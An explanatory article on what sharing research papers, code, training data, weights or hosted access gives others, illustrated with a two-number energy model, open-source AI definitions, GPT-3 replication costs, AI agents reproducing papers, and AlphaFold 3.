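# Sharing research papers and sharing trained models: what each gives other people, and who benefits

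## What papers, code, data and trained models each contain

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn their behaviour from data. Developers can share how to build such a system, usually in a research paper, or share the trained model itself, which is a file of numbers and a program that runs them. Some developers share both, and some share neither. They can also share the training code and training data separately.

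Someone who has only the paper can rebuild the system if they have the data, computing power and skill. If they have the trained model, they can use it right away, though it may work badly in conditions unlike those in its training data. Developers, companies and governments disagree about whether sharing papers or sharing models does more good. Much of that disagreement depends on what each contains, which a very small model is enough to illustrate.

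### A model with two numbers

Suppose a frozen-food plant wants to predict its daily electricity use from the weather. Its refrigeration works harder on hot days, so the engineers assume that energy use climbs in a straight line with the outdoor temperature:

energy = w × temperature + b

Here w is the extra energy for each additional degree, and b is the energy the plant uses at 0 °C. The engineers know neither number at the start. They have a log of three days (a real one would cover a year or more): 51 megawatt-hours at 10 °C, 68 at 20 °C and 91 at 30 °C. To find w and b they use least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared errors:

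w = Σ(T − T̄)(E − Ē) / Σ(T − T̄)²

b = Ē − w × T̄

T and E are each day's temperature and energy, a bar marks an average, and Σ means "add up over all the days". The averages are 20 °C and 70 megawatt-hours. The top sum is (−10 × −19) + (0 × −2) + (10 × 21) = 400. The bottom sum is 100 + 0 + 100 = 200, so w = 400 / 200 = 2. Then b = 70 − 2 × 20 = 30. The line's predictions for the three days are off by 1, 2 and 1 megawatt-hours, and no other straight line has a smaller sum of squared errors.

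The engineers needed a method (a straight line and least squares), a script to do the sums, the log, and a moment of computing. They got two numbers, 2 and 30. In machine learning, this procedure is called training, and the numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Strictly, only w is a weight and b is a "bias", as Google's *Linear regression* explains, but in everyday use "weights" covers both.

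Building engineers use a real version of this model, called the energy signature. In *Estimation of Building Energy Demand Characteristics using Bayesian Statistics* (2025), the slope is the rate at which a building loses heat, and the intercept is the part of its demand that does not depend on the weather. Both values are specific to each building, so *WattScale* (2020) fits a separate base load and separate slopes to each building's readings.

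The same goes for plants. Say a bakery has w = 0.8 and b = 95, because its ovens run whatever the weather. On a 25 °C day it uses 115 megawatt-hours, but the frozen-food plant's values would give a prediction of 80. The bakery can't use that plant's 2 and 30, but it can use the method if a straight line fits its energy use too. A straight line may not fit. *Development and application of a machine learning supported methodology* (2018) argues that energy use in industrial buildings often needs more complex models than ordinary linear regression.

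### From two numbers to trillions

The systems behind chatbots work on the same principle with far more numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as layers of connected nodes in which each weight is the strength of one connection. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Unlike in the plant example, no formula gives the answer in one step, so the computer starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly makes small changes to all of them.

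Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, trained its Olmo 3 language models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first stage alone (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This general stage is called pre-training. Later stages adapt the model to reasoning, conversation or a particular task. Further training of this kind on a smaller set of data is called fine-tuning. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints.

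Size also affects whether repeating the training gives the same model. Anyone who runs the plant's script on the plant's log gets 2 and 30 every time, but large models are harder to reproduce. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, notes in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that even a system's creators find its training hard to replicate reliably. Someone who has the paper, the code and all the data should therefore expect to get a model that behaves much like the original but has different weights.

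A large model's weights also explain very little about its answers, although they contain everything it needs to produce them. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) calls an energy model with three coefficients interpretable, since one stands for heating, one for cooling and one for everything else. Nobody can go through a few trillion weights that way, and researchers still poorly understand how large models work internally.

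### What each item gives a recipient

In **the paper**, the plant's engineers might write, "We fitted a straight line to daily energy use against mean outdoor temperature by least squares." The bakery can use that sentence to find its own w and b if it keeps a log and employs someone who can do the sums. The sentence leaves out the plant's values, 2 and 30, and its log. It probably also leaves out small decisions, such as whether the engineers dropped the days when the plant stood idle. A large model involves many such decisions, and building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some documents that accompany a model, such as model cards and system cards, contain much less than a method paper and mainly describe the finished product and its test results.

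**The code.** Training code turns data into weights. Inference code applies finished weights to a new input, which for the plant means multiplying by 2 and adding 30. Anyone with the training code can see exactly which days the engineers dropped, and much else that a paper leaves vague. Running it also takes data and a powerful enough computer. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that outsiders mostly cannot run code that depends on software libraries only the developer has.

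**The data.** With the log, other people can check the engineers' arithmetic, try fitting a curve instead of a line, or notice that the readings stop at 10 °C. The log alone contains no method, so recipients must supply their own. Privacy is a bigger obstacle to sharing than storage is. The plant's log would also show competitors when the plant was running. Solaiman and colleagues consider the Pile, a 1,346-gigabyte text collection that developers have used to build many models, relatively easy to host.

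**The weights** give predictions at once, with no log and no training. The recipient needs the inference code and a machine with enough memory to hold the weights, which for the largest models means a rack of specialised chips. The recipient can also change the weights, for example by raising b from 30 to 35 if the plant installs a compressor that draws another 5 megawatt-hours a day. But 2 and 30 don't show what range of temperatures the log covered, so someone who uses them at −15 °C gets a prediction of zero with no warning that it is unreliable.

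With **hosted access**, the plant keeps the model's numbers and puts up a web page where visitors enter a temperature and get an energy figure. Programmers can send the same request through an application programming interface (API). Users need very little equipment because the host supplies the hardware. But Solaiman and colleagues point out that the host can monitor how people use the model, limit or block them, and change the model without notice, and that users must send the host any data they want processed. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model without seeing it.

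A visitor to the plant's page could work out the whole model from two requests, one showing that 0 °C gives 30 and the other that 10 °C gives 50. A model with trillions of weights can't be worked out from so few requests, but people can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish releasing a component from making it accessible. A developer may publish weights that most universities lack the machines to run. A closed model with a good chat page may reach far more people, though the host sets the terms of use.

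### Open weights and open source AI

"Open weights" means that anyone may download a model's trained numbers, whether or not the developer publishes anything about the data or the training code. "Open source AI" is a stronger term. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

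Those freedoms are worth little to someone who lacks the materials, so the definition also lists what a developer has to provide:

- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- "data information", which must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

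For the third item, a developer must share the training data that the law allows it to share and say where to find any that is public or for sale. It must describe data it cannot share, such as patient records, in enough detail that, in the Initiative's example, a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5 were among those that passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok did not.

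In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, published by the Open Source Initiative in September 2026, Katie Steen-James grants that open weights let people run a model on their own machines, choose a host and fine-tune on their own data. But she argues that they still limit the freedom to modify a model and do not fully give people the freedom to study it, because anyone who wants to know why a model produced an output needs the code and the data, or at least a description of the data. As an example, she cites a study in which researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot them.

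The evidence supports her point about studying models. Two studies would have been impossible with final weights alone, because they needed checkpoints saved during training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) follows a model's language ability as it develops over ten checkpoints, and uses OLMo 2 because it seemed the best model of its size with enough checkpoints available. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 checkpoints from the three stages of Olmo 3's base training.

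Her claim about modifying is harder to assess, since it depends on what counts as a modification. The owner of "2 and 30" can raise b, or adjust both numbers to a new log, but cannot remove a faulty week from the original log and fit the line again. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, has this last kind of change in mind in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, where he complains that users can run and further train such models but cannot customise them as they could real open-source software. Yet the Initiative concedes, in its answers to questions about the definition, that practitioners do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model. A factory that wants to adapt a model to its own machines may well need only the weights and fine-tuning code.

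### The dispute over training data

Other critics think the Initiative conceded too much by accepting a description in place of the data. Schneier (2024) argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a contributor to the Initiative's forum compares Llama with the database program PostgreSQL. If every running copy of PostgreSQL vanished, anyone with its source code could compile it again, but if every copy of Llama's weights vanished, nobody could rebuild them without the data and the code.

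The Initiative rejects the comparison. It says people write source code line by line, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training. It also makes the practical argument that many developers may lawfully train on data they may not share. Copyright and privacy law often impose this restriction, and much Indigenous knowledge has its own protections. What counts as "public domain" also varies by country, so a developer confident of its own right to use a text cannot promise the same right to a recipient abroad. If the definition required developers to release all the data, open source AI would be possible only in fields where all the data is open, which would exclude most of medicine. Schneier accepts this last point and suggests a separate name for partly open models.

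In the two-number model, the log does behave like source code, because running the script on the log gives exactly 2 and 30 again. If the plant cannot publish its log, a good description ("365 daily readings, 10 to 30 °C, idle days removed") still lets the bakery compile a log of the same form and fit its own line. But the description does not let anyone check that the plant's engineers did what they wrote, or find the faulty meter that pushed w too high. Data information is therefore very useful to people who want to build something similar, but much less useful to people who want to audit the original.

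A second objection to releasing data is its size. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, reports that some developers doubt whether such enormous datasets can feasibly be distributed. Ai2 has distributed a large text dataset, releasing a pool of 9 trillion tokens for pre-training alongside Olmo 3, and a much smaller sample for people with less computing power. The legal obstacle looks harder to overcome than size.

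Governments have since moved slightly towards the critics. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a non-binding vocabulary with four labels. "Weights Available" covers free weights whose licence restricts their use, and "Open Weights" covers weights under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, except where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the data in every case. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the labels, acknowledges that the labels leave less room for withholding data than its own definition does.

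### Who shares what: Claude, Kimi K3 and Olmo 3

Three current families of language models show how widely releases differ. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is closed. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists it with OpenAI's GPT models as available only through an API. Researchers who need a source for Claude Opus 5 cite its system card, as *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) does. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has open weights and a technical report, and Olmo 3 is fully open.

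| | Claude | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written account | System cards | Technical report | Technical report with the full recipe |
| Weights | Not released | Final weights | Final weights and checkpoints from every stage |
| Code | Not released | Code to run the model, parts of the infrastructure | Code for data processing, training and testing |
| Training data | Not released | Not released | The training text itself, plus larger source pools |
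| Hosted access | Yes, and no other kind | Yes, from Moonshot AI and other hosts | Public demonstration |

Kimi K3 shows why models need to be labelled carefully. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. Anyone may download it, but under the licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if its group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. In the G7's vocabulary, this restriction makes the model "Weights Available". Willison credits the company for consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source".

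The report released with Kimi K3 is no substitute for the training data. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* finds that Moonshot AI described how it collected the data but released none of the data itself. NVIDIA's (2026) model card for its own hosted copy lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

Olmo 3 has no such gaps, and a user can trace a chain of its reasoning back to the training text. It is also a far weaker and smaller model, with 32 billion parameters in its largest version, about a ninetieth of Kimi K3's total. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, Ettinger and colleagues report 57.5 per cent for their best model. Moonshot AI reports 93.5 for Kimi K3 and 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 on the Diamond subset of that test. The two teams did not run identical tests, but the 36-point gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. Anyone choosing among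 the three today therefore has to weigh how much is released against how well the model performs. Many other models fall in between. Lambert's example is NVIDIA's Nemotron family, for which the company releases a good part of the data, but not all of it.

People still disagree about which kind of sharing serves the wider community better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, while others might hinder science or concentrate power if their weights stayed closed. A developer cannot recall weights or a paper once people have downloaded them, but a reader needs to do much more work to turn a paper into a working system.

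The answer also depends on who is asking. The bakery needs the method and has no use for the plant's numbers. A small hospital with few records and no machine-learning staff may get nothing from a method it cannot carry out. Its only way to use AI may be somebody else's weights, provided they work on its patients. Researchers who study how models learn want the data and the checkpoints most. "Serving the community" can mean letting more people use AI, build it, profit from it or govern it, and a release that helps with one of these may do little for the others.

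## Rebuilding a system from its published paper

The bakery could rebuild the frozen-food plant's energy model in an afternoon, because one sentence covered the method and the calculations were short. Rebuilding a modern AI system takes the same kinds of work on a far larger scale. The people rebuilding it have to recover the specification, write the code, obtain the data, find the training settings, pay for the computing and check the result against the original. If their independent copy gives the published results, they have replicated the system. Papers tend to leave out some detail needed at each step, and often nobody notices the gap until a later step goes wrong.

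### What each step takes, and what papers leave out

Few authors write a specification, an exact list of what to build. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had to write one for each of the 20 papers in *PaperBench*, OpenAI's test of whether AI can replicate machine-learning papers. For each paper, they worked with one of the original authors to list everything a replicator must get right, and the lists came to 8,316 items in total. One item, for a program that learns from numerical rewards, is to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply by 32 and round down. Someone who knew only that the method sorts rewards into bins might use 10 bins, and would get a program that runs normally and perhaps learns a little worse. The team had picked papers with enough detail to rebuild from, but still wrote an addendum of authors' clarifications for every one.

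Then someone has to write the code. Papers describe the algorithm but leave out most of the engineering, such as how to divide a model among hundreds of chips or restart it after a crash. Some of that engineering would not transfer anyway. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier studied how OpenAI's language model GPT-3 spread to other developers. One researcher told him that every company has somewhat different hardware and has to design its training around it. Mistakes in the new code can also be hard to find. A crash is easy to notice, but an arithmetic error may only make the finished model slightly worse. Starace and colleagues found that the original authors' code is often incomplete or has bugs, so consulting it does not always help.

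Papers on large models often name the sources of the training text without listing the documents or the filters. Assembling a substitute is slow. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, built the Pile for this purpose, and removing duplicates from its web pages took several days of computing. Outsiders usually cannot get medical or industrial data at all. If the rebuilt model scores lower than the original, its builders can't easily tell whether the data or a bug caused the difference.

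The training settings, or hyperparameters, are numbers that people choose before training starts. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each correction moves the weights. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the model may still be poor when the money runs out. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) set a sensible standard for disclosure. To meet it, a paper had to give either the final values or both the selection method and the range searched. Saying only "We used a grid search" did not count. A team without the settings can find its own by training many small models and looking for a pattern, but this increases its computing bill.

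Authors who report their computing at all often report only the final training run. Cottier's model of the whole bill shows how much that can hide:

cost = K × Q × P × D / U

Q is the number of arithmetic operations in the final run, and P is the list price of one operation on a rented chip at full speed. D is the share of the list price that the team pays. U is the share of the chip's full speed that the team achieves. K is the total amount of computing, including trials and failures, divided by the amount in the final run.

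GPT-3's final run took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. At Google Cloud's 2022 price for Nvidia's A100 chip, Q × P comes to about $820,000. Cottier supposes that a top laboratory owns its chips (D = 0.3), runs them at half speed (U = 0.5) and needs as much computing again for trials (K = 2), which brings its cost to about $980,000. A small team with some experience might rent chips at a one-year discount (D = 0.63), reach 30 per cent of full speed (U = 0.3) and use five times the computing of the final run in total (K = 5). It would pay about $8.6 million for the same model. Owning the chips accounts for a factor of about two in the difference, and wasting less computing, which is mostly a matter of experience, accounts for a factor of about four. Cottier calls his cost model too simple, but the comparison still suggests that a budget based on a paper's description of the final run may be far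 too low.

The last step is to check the copy against the original. Their weights will differ, so replicators must decide how similar the results need to be, and they often have only the published scores for comparison. (When a developer releases weights as well, as DeepSeek did with its model R1, they can run both models on the same inputs.) Raff accepted a replication if his own code confirmed at least 75 per cent of a paper's claims. If the authors had measured a 700-fold speed-up and he got 300-fold, he accepted it as the same order of magnitude. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10 per cent. If a copy falls short of the published scores and the authors did not report how much their scores vary from run to run, the replicator may not know whether the copy is faulty, the paper is wrong, or the authors had a lucky run.

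### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Some of what a paper leaves out is knowledge that its authors never put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. *The TEA Set*, a 1974 study by the sociologist Harry Collins, examined its role in building the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. After a Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, several British laboratories set out to build their own. Collins interviewed the scientists and found that nobody got a laser working from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had personal contact with people who had built one, through visits, telephone calls or colleagues who changed jobs. Advice from a go-between who had never built a working laser was not enough.

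Secrecy explains part of this, because some of the laboratories were rivals and answered questions selectively. But the builders also did not know everything that made their own lasers work. In later writing, Collins gives the example of an electrical lead that had to be short. A circuit diagram shows what a wire connects but not its length. People who copied the layout of a working laser got the length right without thinking about it.

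Software should suffer less from this, since a computer follows only explicit instructions. *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (1995), by Jonathan Buckheit and David Donoho of Stanford, describes a computational paper as an advertisement for the scholarship, which is the complete software and instructions behind the figures. They credited the idea to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout. On that view, a team that publishes its code and data supplies the details needed to rebuild its system, the equivalent of the laser's wire lengths.

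I think that is right for someone who wants to run the same computation again, but less so for someone who wants to train at twice the size or on other chips or data, because the code contains the choices that worked and usually no record of the ones that failed. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) write in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that a paper "lossily compresses the research that led to a discovery", meaning that some detail is lost for good. Published code loses less, but the failed experiments are often what a team with different hardware most needs to know about.

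### Raff's 255 attempts

If authors know things that are not in their papers, asking them should help. Raff's survey offers some evidence on this, although he was looking for anything that made a paper easier to replicate. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to implement 255 machine-learning papers, the oldest from 1984, in his own code. He excluded papers whose released code he had looked at before succeeding, and papers by colleagues or close friends. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5 per cent. An earlier study had put the figure at 26 per cent, but its authors had only checked whether papers contained the details they thought necessary, without trying to rebuild anything.

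Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with successful replication. One of the strongest associations was with whether the authors answered his emails; a link that strong would appear by chance about six times in a hundred million. The ten also included whether the authors gave their settings, the difficulty of the algorithm, the computing it needed and the kind of pseudocode (an outline of the program in half-formal language). *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, which summarises the study, adds that mainly empirical papers were easier to replicate, and that pseudocode made replication harder when it repeatedly referred readers to other parts of the paper.

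The link with email fits what Collins found about personal contact, but it may not be entirely causal, because researchers who write sound papers may also be more willing to answer questions about them. The link with readability, the strongest, is partly circular, because Raff scored readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete program.

Raff found that papers whose authors released code were not significantly more replicable than other papers. He never used the released code, so his result doesn't show whether reading it helps. The year of publication made no difference either, which he took to mean that machine learning either had no replication crisis or had been in one for decades.

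This record comes from one man, who chose the topics, and from a time when many of the papers needed only a desktop computer. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes three measures that NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, introduced in 2019 after worries about reproducibility had spread: a code submission policy, a community replication challenge and a checklist for authors. None of these measures pays for computing, and by then the systems that most people wanted to copy were becoming very expensive.

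### GPT-3, and what its paper was worth

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The paper described a language model with 175 billion parameters and detailed its design and main training settings. Leading laboratories now publish such details less often. OpenAI kept the weights, training code and full dataset private, but offered hosted access to the model.

Two groups openly set out to copy GPT-3. EleutherAI reached only 20 billion parameters with GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. Meta's OPT-175B matched GPT-3 in size and roughly in ability in May 2022. Rethink Priorities counts it as the first successful explicit replication, after 23 months. Meta gave the largest version only to researchers who applied, and comparable models that anyone could download took more than two years to appear. But DeepMind had a better model of its own, Gopher, within seven months.

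Cottier estimates OpenAI's total computing cost for GPT-3 at $49 million, with a 90 per cent range of $15 million to $130 million, and Meta's for OPT-175B at $6 million ($4 million to $10 million). His estimates for the final training runs are $12 million and $1.7 million, a difference due mainly to Meta's better chips. Each project took roughly three months, with a core team of about 25 people at OpenAI and 11 at Meta. The replication was much cheaper than the original, but still far beyond the means of a typical university group. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company or independent group had replicated GPT-3 on its own by then.

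He also estimated what each published or missing item was worth to the people doing the copying:

| Item | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings, published | Saved 8% of the computing cost of a replication, about $440,000 | 1% to 20%, or $68,000 to $1.6 million |
| The same settings, for EleutherAI | Shortened the project by 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Training code, had OpenAI published it | Would have saved EleutherAI 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
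| The same code, for Meta | Would have saved 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large dataset and processing code, not available | Delayed EleutherAI by 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

Cottier based the 8 per cent on two estimates of how much of a project's computing goes into finding good settings: his own guess of 35 per cent and an expert's figure of about 10 per cent. He gave the expert's figure three times the weight of his own, which makes (3 × 10 + 35) / 4, or about 16 per cent. He then halved it, because a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models. He explains his reasoning openly, but the result is very uncertain and, like all the figures in the table, is one researcher's judgement. He based the two months for code on the experience of EleutherAI's volunteers, most of them far from full-time, who worked on their software for over a year.

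By these estimates, the same code would have been worth about four times as much to EleutherAI's volunteers as to Meta, which had experienced engineers and depended less on other people's programs. Releasing code therefore seems to help weaker teams most, provided they can pay for the training run.

A later paper made that run cheaper for everyone. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for the error L that a language model should reach, given its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D it trains on (D no longer stands for a discount here):

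L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which works out to 3.15 × 10²³ operations. DeepMind's formula gives a predicted error of about 2.0025 for a model of that size trained on that much text. Cottier looked for the fewest operations that would reach the same error and found that a model of about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens would need 1.05 × 10²³, a third as many. DeepMind did not release the weights of the model it built to test the formula, but anyone who read the paper could still apply the formula, although they would need about four times as much text as GPT-3 used.

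Cottier concluded that the published details, which came out immediately, did more to spread the ability to build GPT-3-like models than the code, datasets and weights, which came out late or never. He guessed that wide access to OPT-175B and a similar open model, BLOOM, would speed up progress on practical tasks by only about half a month (with a range of zero to two months). He also guessed that it would barely affect the development of more advanced models, because the leading laboratories already had better models than these two.

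That is good evidence about the effect of publishing details early and releasing weights two years later, but it doesn't show what releasing the weights early would have done. Cottier thought that the need for computing power and skilled people would have held back new models even if the weights had come much sooner. That seems plausible for a laboratory that wants to train the next model, but it doesn't follow for someone who only wanted to use GPT-3 and had to wait two years for a comparable model to run on their own machines.

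GPT-3 showed that making a language model much larger improved its performance, and Cottier thought that drawing attention to this mattered as much as publishing the details. DeepMind and Google had the same paper to read, but DeepMind was already interested and had a better model in seven months. Google, which Cottier thought had been paying less attention, took an estimated 18 months.

### What AI agents change

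Much of this work is reading, programming and debugging, and AI agents now do a good deal of it. An agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, read the results and continue on its own.

PaperBench gives an agent one of its 20 papers and the addendum, and forbids it to look at the authors' code. The agent has to submit a complete program, which the testers run on a fresh machine so that the agent cannot pass off numbers it typed in as results. Another language model then grades the outcome against the list of requirements, which is arranged as a tree. Each requirement with nothing below it gets 1 or 0, and every other requirement gets the weighted average of those directly below it. The score at the top of the tree is the overall result, given as a percentage.

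For the plant's energy model, such a tree might have three items: write the least-squares code (weight 2), run it on the log (weight 1) and get 2 and 30 (weight 1). An agent whose code runs properly but gives the wrong line scores (2 + 1) / 4, or 75 per cent. Partial credit of this kind matters a great deal in PaperBench, where only 566 of the 8,316 items test whether a result matches the paper. The rest test whether the code looks right or whether it ran.

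The best agent in 2025, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0 per cent in the main test. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's model o1. The human score is a reason for caution about calling a paper "sufficient" for replication, because these papers were well regarded and came with their authors' clarifications.

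In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team reported PaperBench Code-Dev scores of 93.0 per cent for its model Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Claude Fable 5. Code-Dev is a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it. The comparable earlier score is o1's 43.4 per cent on Code-Dev in 2025, so the improvement in 16 months is still very large. Some of it may come from memorisation, since the papers date from 2024 and most of the authors' own code has long been online. Starace and colleagues also found that a high Code-Dev score only weakly predicted success on the full test.

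Agents score lower on tests that do run the work. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 tasks from published papers, most of them in physical sciences such as antenna design, photonics and chemistry. Each agent got the paper, a statement of what to reproduce, the specialist software, the data and the computing power. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, earned 59 per cent of the available credit on average but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any of the ten agents. On average, the agents scored about 62 per cent both for setting up the model and for running it, but 43 per cent for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. In a task that involved simulating a component that couples light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 41.9 per cent for that last step. A copy like that would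 look finished to someone who could not judge the physics. Scores also varied widely by field, from 34 per cent for radio-frequency filters to 84 per cent for computational materials science, so the overall average is a poor guide to how well an agent would reproduce any particular paper.

AI agents do much better when people share more than the paper. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, for which Berkeley researchers deleted the central piece of code from 48 papers' software and left the rest in place. Given five hours for each and no internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote replacements that beat the originals in 28 cases. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that went through 4,452 published packages of code and data and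 flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Not every flag will matter to a paper's conclusion, but where authors share code and data, checking is now cheap enough to do for thousands of articles, which hardly anyone would have paid people to check by hand.

Agents may also be picking up some of the tacit knowledge. Falck and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a much larger coding agent. In each of 242 practice tasks, it had to reproduce a figure that the researchers had blacked out of a machine-learning paper. It had an hour on a seventh of one high-end chip, so it often had to design a smaller experiment that still tested the same claim. An automated judge scored each attempt against the real figure, and Faraday learned from the scores. On papers from other sciences that it had not trained on, Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 per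 cent of tasks. The margins were modest, at 6 to 8 per cent on average, and the experiments were far smaller than a full-scale training run. Collins's laser builders needed somebody who had already succeeded. The judge filled a similar role for Faraday because it had the real figure, and it could mark thousands of attempts.

The specification and the code are now much cheaper to produce from a paper than they were for EleutherAI. An agent can also search for settings overnight without supervision, although every trial still uses computing power. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own work. Agents handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs and finished 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models. Some OpenAI researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents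 a day. A bakery or a small hospital won't spend nearly that much, but rebuilding a system from a modest paper doesn't require it. Starace and colleagues (2025) put the cost of a 12-hour attempt by o1 at about $400.

An agent can download a public dataset, clean it and document what it did, but it can't recover private patient records from a paper that only summarises them. PaperBench avoids this problem by excluding papers that would require new data from people. It also excludes papers that depend on closed models or need training across several machines, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that an agent could rebuild a system like GPT-3.

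Cottier's cost formula gives a rough idea of what agents could save on such a system. A very good agent could make up for some of the small team's inexperience by reducing wasted trials (K) and keeping the chips busier (U). With his numbers, that would reduce the small team's cost from $8.6 million to about $2.1 million. The agent would not get the team a large laboratory's discount on chips, and it could shrink the final run only by finding a more efficient method, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. The final run for the largest current models costs far more than GPT-3's did, and a team that can't afford it could not rebuild the model even from a complete paper.

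## AlphaFold 3 and AlphaChip: two papers published before their models

Google published *Nature* papers on two of its scientific AI systems well before it released the trained models. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. Outside researchers could use it only through a website for six months before they could get the weights. AlphaChip arranges the components of computer chips, and Google released its weights more than three years after the paper. Other teams tried to rebuild both systems. They soon had working equivalents of AlphaFold 3, but researchers still disagree about whether AlphaChip beats much older methods.

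### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, folded into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can do. Myoglobin, for example, stores oxygen in muscle, and its shape includes a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, which can pick up and release oxygen. The order of a protein's amino acids is easy to find, but its shape is slow to work out. The traditional method is to grow a crystal of the protein and determine the structure from how it scatters X-rays, which can take months or years. Biologists have put about 200,000 structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

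In 2020 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. One of its inputs is a multiple sequence alignment, a grid that lines up the protein with related proteins from other organisms. If the amino acids at two positions tend to change together across these proteins, the positions probably touch in the folded protein. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and a description of its design, but did not release the training code or the alignments it had computed for training.

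Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes how OpenFold filled that gap. Mohammed AlQuraishi, now a professor at Columbia University, founded the project with two colleagues in 2021. They wrote their own training code and used four million hours of donated computing to make a public set of alignments. Their first training run largely succeeded, and they released the results in June 2022. Training the model themselves also let them study how it learned, and they found that it reached 90 per cent of its final accuracy in the first 3 per cent of the training time.

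AlphaFold 3 also predicts how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA or a small molecule. Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a protein, so this ability made the model much more valuable commercially.

### A paper, a website and a protest

Abramson, Adler and colleagues published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* on 8 May 2024, with pseudocode but no working code or weights. Some of them worked at DeepMind and others at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Isomorphic had full access to the model and the right to use it commercially. Everyone else could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work, with limits on the number of predictions and the choice of small molecules.

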